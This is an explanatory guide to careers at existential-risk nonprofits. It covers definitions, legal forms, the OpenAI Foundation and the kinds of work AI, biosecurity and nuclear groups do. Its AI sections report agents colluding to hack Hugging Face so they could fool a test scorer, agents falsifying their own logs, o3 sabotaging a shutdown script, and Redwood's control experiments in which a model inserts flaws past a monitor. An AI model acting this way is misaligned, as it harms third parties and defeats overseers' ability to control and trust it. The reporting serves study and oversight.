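# Working at nonprofits focused on existential risk: the organisations and how to evaluate a role

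## What counts as an existential-risk nonprofit

An existential-risk nonprofit has no owners who take profits, and it tries to lower the chance of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Most work on the dangers of advanced AI, and fewer on engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They include research institutes, policy groups, campaigns, training programmes and charitable funders. They range in size from one person with a grant to the OpenAI Foundation, which has more assets than any other charity in the United States and controls the company that makes ChatGPT.

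People in the field use the label "existential-risk nonprofit" loosely. A job seeker often can't tell from it how much of an employer's work bears on extinction, or even whether the employer is a nonprofit. It is debatable whether the OpenAI Foundation belongs on the list, and other organisations are also hard to classify.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. People can recover from an "endurable" harm, or at least find ways to cope with it, while a "terminal" harm kills its victims or cripples them for good. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on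 Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, however horrible. Bostrom therefore left out a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. He did include some futures in which nobody dies suddenly, such as one where people live on but can never develop any further.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defined existential risks more simply as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. He also argued that, on many theories of value, even a small cut in existential risk has enormous expected value. This argument is a large part of why the field treats existential risk as a priority. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, similarly defined an existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020) as one that threatens to destroy humanity's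 long-term potential.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. Bostrom treated an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk, partly because nobody can be sure that it wouldn't be one. He thought a smaller nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, was not an existential risk because it would not permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

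*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects to the broad definition. It argues that if "terminal" includes a lasting fall in the quality of life, people can live through a terminal event. The essay contrasts the broad definition with the narrower one used by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose website defined the term as a threat to "the existence of our entire species". A group that tries to prevent a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship works on existential risk in Bostrom's sense but not in the Cambridge sense, so it is worth asking an employer which one they mean.

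### The legal forms

In the United States, the usual form is the 501(c)(3) organisation, named after a section of the tax code. It pays no federal income tax on its charitable income, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it cannot support candidates for office and can lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby without limit for its stated purpose and take some part in elections, but its donors generally get no deduction. Some policy groups run one of each. An analyst at the 501(c)(3) might write about what a bill would do, while a colleague at the 501(c)(4) asks senators to vote for it.

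A UK charity must have purely charitable purposes and serve the public. Its trustees, who are usually unpaid, are legally responsible for it. The charity can campaign for a change in the law that serves its purposes, but it can't back a political party. Some British nonprofits never register as charities and operate as companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders.

Many young projects are not legal entities. An established charity, called a fiscal sponsor, receives their donations, signs their contracts and employs their staff, usually for a percentage of their income. The employment contract may therefore name a different organisation from the job advert, and the arrangement may change after a person joins. *What we learned spinning out a project from Hive to Sentient*, an account from animal advocacy, reports that full separation took about nine months from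 the decision, though the organisers thought many projects could do it in three to five.

At a university centre, the university is the employer, and the centre depends on the university to survive. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened in 2005 and closed in 2024.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company whose shareholders can make money from it. Unlike an ordinary company, a PBC "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission" (OpenAI, 2025). That duty is real, but it doesn't make the company a nonprofit, however charitable the mission sounds.

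Organisations also change form. Luthien, a very small AI safety group, announced during its time in a 2026 start-up programme that it would convert from a nonprofit to a PBC. Its reasons were that the programme accepts only for-profits, that grants arrived more slowly than the market moved, and that it was still waiting for the US tax authority to rule on whether donors could deduct their gifts.

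### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 it announced a new structure, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the Foundation received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, which will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

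The New York Times later obtained the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. According to its report, which appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of that year. It had started the year with about $14 million on hand.

The Foundation has real formal power over OpenAI Group. It appoints every director and can replace them at any time. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a watchdog coalition, adds that the Foundation can halt a model's release on safety grounds.

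Critics doubt that the directors will use this power, because most of them also sit on the company's board. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as a director, and he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment brought the number of Foundation directors without a vote at the company to two out of eleven, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest, because the same people must put the charitable mission first on the Foundation's board and face pressure for investor returns on the company's board.

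Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the more the company succeeds, the more money the nonprofit will have for its philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, some observers cited Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation as a precedent, since it controls pharmaceutical companies and funds science from its stake. Critics replied that the two cases differ in important ways.

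In 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he had won concessions on OpenAI's recapitalization plan to ensure that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that safety would take priority (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*). On 16 November 2026 he sued. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that in July some of them broke out and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The defendants include the Foundation as well as the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that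 every major lab has found.

The OpenAI Foundation is legally a nonprofit, and part of its grantmaking goes to reducing risks from AI. But it also controls OpenAI Group, a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models. The Foundation's effect on existential risk probably depends far more on how its board uses that control than on any grant. Although the two organisations share a mission statement, a grants officer at the Foundation has a nonprofit job, while an engineer at OpenAI Group does not.

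### Ought, a think tank and a talent programme

Ought was a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people reason well. In September 2023 it spun off its main product, a research assistant called Elicit, as a public benefit corporation. According to the board's statement, Ought (2023), three directors with no conflict of interest in the new company, including Christiano, made the decision with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation of the intellectual property. Ought sold the intellectual property to the new company, kept an equity stake, and transferred most of its staff there. Elicit raised $9 million in seed funding.

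Some people in the field object that donors paid for research that now belongs to a company. A friend of Elicit's founders has defended the outcome with rough figures from Ought's tax filings. According to these, the nonprofit spent about $10 million over its life, and selling Elicit shares brought back about $8 million in cash that it can spend on its mission. If those figures are right, the donors did fairly well. But someone who joined Ought in 2022 to work at a nonprofit could have been at a start-up with investors a year or so later, doing much the same work. Ought still counts as a nonprofit and Elicit does not, though Ought's board expected it to do very little for several years.

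Conversely, a security think tank may work on crisis hotlines between nuclear powers without using the phrase "existential risk" anywhere on its website. If the hotlines make all-out war between the countries with the largest arsenals less likely, the work lowers an existential risk by Bostrom's definition. If they connect only regional rivals, the work lowers a global catastrophic risk, which may still be an excellent reason to take the job. An applicant can learn little about the work from the think tank's vocabulary, which mostly reflects who its funders and readers are.

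Surveys of AI safety organisations also include some whose work has little to do with extinction. The Human Line Project, for example, collects accounts of "AI psychosis", in which heavy chatbot use accompanies a mental health crisis.

Some employers work on existential risk alongside other causes. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, offers mentoring and scholarships of up to $10,000 for work on biosecurity, climate, global health and AI. Estimates put the AI share of its money and effort at 10% to 25%. An analyst measuring the size of the field might reasonably count a fifth of its staff, but an applicant needs to know what the particular post involves, because a mentor for AI projects might work on AI risk every day while a colleague never does.

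### How many people work in the field

The fullest public count covers only AI and dates from September 2025. It gives about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in technical AI safety and about 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022, the same analyst estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Technical staff grew by about 21% a year, according to a curve fitted to the data.

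The analyst searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each one worked on AI safety. A reader employed at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed at 25 full-time equivalents (FTE), thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant, and the analyst agreed that some of the estimates might be too high. Another reader, a technical researcher at a university, said the count also missed people, because many academics work on AI safety without belonging to any organisation that uses the term. The tables also list Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40, and the non-technical list includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not Anthropic.

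The bigger problem for someone who wants a nonprofit job is that the total includes AI companies and government bodies as well as charities. The breakdown below sorts the active organisations by type of employer and leaves out the smaller Apart Research entry.

| Type of employer | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent nonprofits | 264 | 296 | 560 | 51% |
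| University groups and centres | 136 | 53 | 189 | 17% |
| Companies | 163 | 20 | 183 | 17% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 85 | 136 | 12% |
| Chinese institutes of unclear status | 0 | 35 | 35 | 3% |
| Total | 614 | 489 | 1,103 | 100% |

Roughly half of the jobs were at independent nonprofits, or about two thirds if you include university groups. These shares are imprecise because the headcounts are guesses and a few very small groups have no obvious legal form, so I wouldn't read anything into a difference of a few percentage points. The count doesn't cover biosecurity or nuclear risk.

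For a newer count, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, paid a contractor to map the whole AI safety field in spring 2026, including each organisation's headcount and annual spending. The contractor later published some impressions but no totals, and expected MATS to release a formal report before the end of the year. The data will predate a wave of new funding that arrived just after the contractor finished. Double counting was again a problem because the same few funders held advisory or leadership roles at several organisations, and people working as contractors were hard to assign to any organisation.

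### The risk, the organisation and the post

None of this settles whether a given job is worth taking. People deciding that often treat three separate judgements as one: how important the risk is, how good the organisation is at reducing it, and what this particular post would add.

The importance of a risk is the same for every employer that works on it. A person can be right that AI is the most serious threat of the century and still join a group whose work has no effect on it. An organisation's quality depends on its theory of change, meaning the steps by which it expects its activities to lower the risk, and on how well its staff carry out those steps. Even at an excellent organisation, a person may add little by taking a job if the next applicant would have done it just as well. Their counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would have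 happened otherwise.

Being weak on any one of these can cancel out being strong on the others. A capable accountant who thinks AI is the larger danger might still do more good at a well-run biosecurity charity that has been unable to fill its finance post for a year than at a famous AI institute where she would be one of two hundred strong applicants.

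## What nonprofits working on AI risk do

An organisation's theory of change is easier to judge once you write out its steps. A nonprofit that studies deceptive AI might expect a researcher to invent a test that catches deception, an AI company to adopt the test, the test to flag a dangerous model, and the company to fix the model or not release it. Even good research won't lower the risk if any of these steps fails.

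Directories tend to sort organisations in other ways. *Map of AI Safety v2*, which announced a new edition of a popular directory, lists 16 categories. Some are formats, such as "Podcast" and "Newsletter", which reveal little about how a group hopes to reduce risk. The directory also has a "graveyard" of discontinued projects, which helps when checking whether an employer still exists. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has recommended grants for a charitable funder, advises donors to rely on their own view of what works and support only groups they think "advance good changes in effective ways" (Mowshowitz, 2025). The same advice suits job seekers.

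Sorted by theory of change, most AI nonprofits do one or more of six things: technical research, testing, governance research, campaigning, forecasting and field-building.

### Technical research

Redwood Research, in Berkeley, California, works mainly on "AI control", which means designing safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get around them. In one scheme Redwood tested in 2023, a strong model that the researchers didn't trust wrote code. A weaker model that they did trust rated how suspicious each piece looked, and people checked the most suspicious pieces. The researchers then had the strong model try to insert hidden flaws and measured how often the flaws went undetected.

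FAR.AI looks for weaknesses in AI systems and ways to fix them. Its researchers helped show that a program trained to exploit a superhuman Go-playing AI could beat it almost every time, using a strategy that human players could copy. So a system can be far better than people on average and still fail badly against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, aims to build his proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could also check the actions of other AI systems before they happen.

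All three groups depend on someone else to use what they make. A nonprofit can't install a safeguard inside a company's model, and the company may find the safeguard too slow or too expensive. A method that works on today's models may also stop working on more capable ones. Redwood's work is closer to practical use, because developers could apply its safeguards to models they already run. LawZero first has to show that its kind of AI can be built, but if it succeeds, its work might help in situations where Redwood's safeguards would fail.

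### Testing and investigating models

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It measures what agents can do, whether they might act in ways nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice. It publishes the results in the hope that companies, governments and the public will make better decisions.

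METR used to test mostly single models, but it has begun to assess whole companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to combine these assessments into public reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first round. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

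Palisade Research also tests models, but it relies more on striking public demonstrations. In 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, occasionally even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. A demonstration like this can persuade an official who would never read a technical report, but finding out how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use takes further work.

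The weakest step in this theory of change comes after publication, because a correct warning doesn't reduce risk if the company releases the model anyway. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. The criticism is public, but it's much harder to find out what Anthropic did differently because of it.

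Apollo Research investigates whether models scheme, meaning covertly work against their developers' intentions. It began in 2023 as a project under a nonprofit fiscal sponsor, and it now offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Applicants who care about working for a nonprofit should ask which legal entity would employ them. Press coverage won't settle the question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* counts both Apollo and METR among the "firms", although METR is a nonprofit.

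### Governance research

Governance researchers work out what governments and companies should do about AI. GovAI, which started at Oxford University, studies questions such as how to regulate the most capable models, and it runs fellowships for people who want to enter the field. Forethought looks further ahead. In 2025, for instance, its researchers examined how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power in a country.

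Suppose a researcher finds a reliable way for inspectors to check how much computing power a company has used to train a model. For the method to be used, an official has to hear of it while drafting a rule, the rule has to pass, and a regulator has to enforce it. Many good proposals fail because nobody in government is working on that question at the time.

Companies can adopt an idea faster than legislatures can. In 2023 METR proposed that developers commit in advance to stronger safeguards as their models reached certain measured capabilities, and many developers have since published policies of this kind. Outsiders can compare these policies with METR's proposal. Companies can also weaken the policies where no law requires them.

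### Lobbying and public campaigning

Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington for rules on AI. ControlAI, based in London, briefs politicians on extinction risk and asks them to support its campaign publicly. More than 100 British parliamentarians had done so by the end of 2025. PauseAI organises volunteers who protest and write to their representatives. The Future of Life Institute is best known for open letters and also funds research and lobbies governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once a technical research group, now campaigns for an international halt.

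These groups hope to turn concern into political support, and political support into binding rules. The second step usually fails. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it and newspapers around the world covered it, but no leading company paused. The letter may still have made later regulation more likely by making the subject respectable, though such an effect is very difficult to measure.

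A campaigner's personal views matter more than an engineer's, because a campaign group's main work is promoting its policy position. An accountant who thinks a pause would be a mistake could do useful work for PauseAI, but would be helping it achieve something they oppose.

### Forecasting

Epoch AI collects data on how fast AI is improving and how much computing power companies use. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025), describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research, and has two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and another in which they slow down.

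Forecasters expect people who see a danger earlier to prepare for it earlier. Powerful people do sometimes read forecasts. US Vice President JD Vance, for example, mentioned in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. But a politician can read a forecast and change nothing, or react to one that turns out to be wrong. Forecasters are at least easy to check, because they publish dated predictions that anyone can later compare with what happened.

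### Field-building

Field-building brings people, training, money or coordination to a field. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses about AI safety. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for several months. Constellation hosts fellowships and runs a shared office in Berkeley for people from different organisations.

This theory of change adds a few steps to the start of the other five. A course has to change what a student does, the student has to get a job at an organisation like METR or GovAI, and then that organisation's own theory of change has to work. One good programme can supply staff to many organisations at once, but it may not have caused much of its apparent success if its students would have entered the field anyway.

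Mowshowitz gave training programmes a low priority in his 2025 recommendations because he saw plenty of direct work to fund and expected other donors to support training. As a counterargument, he said that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have far more money to donate, which would be more useful if there were more capable people to spend it on.

| Kind of work | Output an outsider can check | Typical jobs |
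|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Papers with code, and developers' safety reports that describe using the method | Research scientist, machine learning engineer, research manager |
| Testing and investigation | Test results that disclose what access the testers had | Evaluation engineer, investigator, security specialist |
| Governance research | Laws or company policies that contain the group's ideas | Researcher, policy analyst, editor |
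| Lobbying and campaigning | Bill texts, lobbying records and politicians' public statements | Lobbyist, press officer, community organiser |
| Forecasting | Dated predictions and open datasets | Data analyst, forecaster, writer |
| Field-building | Where former participants work a few years later | Programme manager, teacher, recruiter, office manager |

All six kinds also need people to handle finance, hiring, legal work and computer systems. These jobs are easier to overlook because organisations rarely publish anything about them.

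### A worked case: the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that their assessment would inform its own report. METR and Redwood published a joint report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

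*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

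The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at better data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI let them use roughly $400,000 worth of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for free.

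The investigators' access had serious limits. They couldn't run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreement excluded the origins of the behaviour, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its planned fixes. METR recommends that a full investigation also reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for its origins, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. However, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and they reported that it had not.

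OpenAI had given the agents a series of hacking exercises, many of them impossible, and had meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. News coverage often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the investigators found that the agents already had a way to generate them. Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all those the investigators found were small tests.

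Wijk and colleagues could not read so much material, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. The same model made up roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no cases of it lying to them but said they couldn't rule it out. Their broad account is probably sound, because they checked many of the messages against the transcripts, but their claims about what motivated the agents are less certain than their counts.

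OpenAI said it had improved its monitoring and done more to isolate models during tests. Its own report showed that it learned of the breach about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 4 September, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, 2026, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*). Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions as part of a planned Senate inquiry (IAPP, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September.

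METR and Redwood deserve only part of the credit for this, because OpenAI had admitted responsibility in July and had described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. The nonprofits mainly added a better account of the agents' aims and of how they had falsified records. That account matters in practice because a company that expects agents to alter its logs has to protect them. METR recommended this on 6 October, and on 22 October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, as METR's *Updates* records. If OpenAI fixes them, the investigation will have led fairly directly to a safer system.

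### How new auditing promises may create work

Before the breach, outside evaluators mostly ran short tests on finished models. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, leaders of the major AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to independent external auditors. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the oversight is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish.

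Anthropic was the first to act, and by 15 October it had given six METR employees computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it couldn't veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. It gave less access to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which needs approval before it publishes.

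OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and plans to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

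In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of what Altman had promised. For example, if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

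So far these agreements have produced a few small teams, some of them temporary. More teams would need engineers to test models, lawyers to negotiate access, writers who can explain findings under tight restrictions, and security staff, because an evaluator with access to several AI companies' secrets is an obvious target. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information.

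Whether more audits lead to more nonprofit jobs depends on who pays for them. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, while the nonprofits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own funds. METR accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI developers, so its growth depends on other donors. (In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.) Paid auditing may therefore go mostly to companies. Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

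A law could create steadier demand for AI audits, since a company can abandon a promise more easily than a legal duty. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both deal with AI auditing. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* discusses SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations that California legislators have advanced. How any such law affects hiring depends on which companies it covers, how often they need an audit, who pays, and whether a nonprofit can qualify as the auditor.

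Anyone considering an embedded post should also ask what they could do afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its rules for evaluators cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period could limit where an evaluator works next.

### Does working closely with developers help?

The argument for working with developers is that they have evidence outsiders can't see. METR and Redwood could not have explained the Hugging Face attack from public information, because the evidence was in OpenAI's private records. Many dangerous behaviours may appear in models that a company uses internally for months before anyone else can test them. A nonprofit can also criticise a developer publicly and keep working with it. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later.

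METR can test a model without the company's permission once the company has released it. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement, as METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* shows. It couldn't have done this with the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Critics worry that evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep their access, since the company being evaluated chooses its evaluator and can decline to invite it back. Readers can't see what an evaluator chose to leave out. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI's feedback led them to edit the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" of their report and make corrections. Most of these changes may have been harmless, but outsiders can't check. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,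 reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams made a similar objection and proposed a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. The body could bring in groups like METR, so investigations would still draw on their expertise but companies would no longer control access. No such body existed when the experts wrote, so in practice evaluators in 2026 had to choose between limited access and none. Limited access looks better as long as evaluators publish the limits, as METR and Redwood did.

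### Making AI development safer, or stopping it

A deeper dispute is whether anyone should be building these systems at all. MIRI is the clearest example of an organisation that changed its approach to the danger. For most of its history it did technical research on how to make advanced AI safe. In 2023 it put policy first, aiming to raise the chance that major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It expected policy and communications to take priority over research from then on.

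MIRI set out its preferred plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally. They would later use it to halt work on the most advanced systems. In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published an example treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research. MIRI was still working on the idea in October 2026, when it updated a memo on China's willingness to cooperate.

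The strongest argument for a halt starts from the claim in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. If that's true, making one developer careful isn't enough, because a less careful one could build the same thing a year later. Better safeguards might even make things worse if they give companies the confidence to build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. Supporters of a halt can also point to an incident in July 2026, when agents that one of the world's leading AI companies was using in a security test attacked another business, and the company took about a week to find out.

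People who work on making present AI development safer reply, with good reason, that there is no treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede in the conference version of the proposal that the political will doesn't yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. Meanwhile, companies keep training models. A safeguard that catches a dangerous agent next year is useful whether governments agree to a halt in 2030 or never do. If the worst risks come from a few avoidable mistakes, fixing those mistakes could prevent a catastrophe without halting AI development.

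Much of the disagreement is about how likely present methods are to produce a superhuman AI that people can control, and how likely governments are to agree on a halt in time. Someone who is very pessimistic about control and moderately hopeful about governments has good reason to prefer MIRI, ControlAI or PauseAI. Redwood looks better to someone with the opposite views. There is little evidence for either estimate, and thoughtful people in the field differ widely on both.

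The two approaches also help each other more than their disagreement suggests. Frightening test results from METR can help a campaigner persuade a senator, and Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a "major warning shot". A treaty would need inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is secretly training a forbidden model. An engineer who worked out how to detect this would be useful both to MIRI and to a regulator who had no intention of stopping AI development.

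## What nonprofits working on biological, nuclear and other risks do

Nonprofits that work on pandemics and nuclear war try to prevent these disasters, much as AI groups try to prevent disasters caused by AI. Some also prepare in case prevention fails. They want to detect a new disease in its first weeks, for example, or feed people after a nuclear war has ruined harvests around the world.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts this work into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen. Response makes a catastrophe less likely to grow until it threatens civilisation worldwide, and can include work done years ahead, such as stockpiling masks. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone or leave survivors who never recover.

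A risk has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability that it does is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. If these were 10%, 20% and 5% for some kind of pandemic (the numbers are invented), the chance of extinction would be 0.1%. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result, so cutting e from 5% to 2.5% reduces the chance of extinction as much as cutting c from 10% to 5%.

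Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that funders should ask how many times they can halve each probability, not how many percentage points they can remove. The first improvements to a neglected layer are usually the cheapest, so a large budget should normally cover all three layers. One person can't spread a career this way, but can look for a layer where easy improvements remain. The formula counts only extinction, so someone who also cares about smaller catastrophes has an extra reason to favour prevention, which stops those too.

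Biosecurity groups put a lot of work into response, while nuclear groups work mostly on prevention, partly because the risks develop differently. An epidemic grows from a few cases, so an early response can be far more effective than a late one. A nuclear war can go from a few people's decision to worldwide destruction in almost no time.

### Biological risk

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US charity, works on biological threats as well as nuclear ones. It set up the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent body in Geneva, because governments had fallen behind the technology. NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* cites an index in which 94% of countries had no national oversight of "dual-use" research, meaning research that could help or harm people. IBBIS works mainly on prevention, promoting international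 norms and giving DNA suppliers free software that spots dangerous orders.

SecureBio aims to delay, detect and defend against pandemics, according to *Securing the future against catastrophic pandemics*. Its detection team, which took the name SecureBio Detection in March 2026, sequences the genetic material in city wastewater and nasal swabs. Sequencing can detect a virus nobody was looking for, whereas an ordinary test checks for one known virus. By March, SecureBio and its partners had published 1.3 trillion sequencing reads (short stretches of genetic code) from wastewater, and the team was moving into a larger laboratory. SecureBio also tests AI models' knowledge of biology, and announced in February that the European Commission had chosen it to develop such tests.

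Detecting an outbreak only helps if someone acts on the warning. A health agency has to believe an unfamiliar signal, confirm it, and start countermeasures while there are still few cases. A biologist at SecureBio can improve the signal but has little control over how the agency responds.

Blueprint Biosecurity works on protection that doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen. It promotes better respirators and ways of cleaning indoor air, including far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs and appears to be much safer for people than conventional germicidal UV. Even if the technology works, manufacturers have to produce it and someone has to pay for it before a pandemic, when few buyers see it as urgent.

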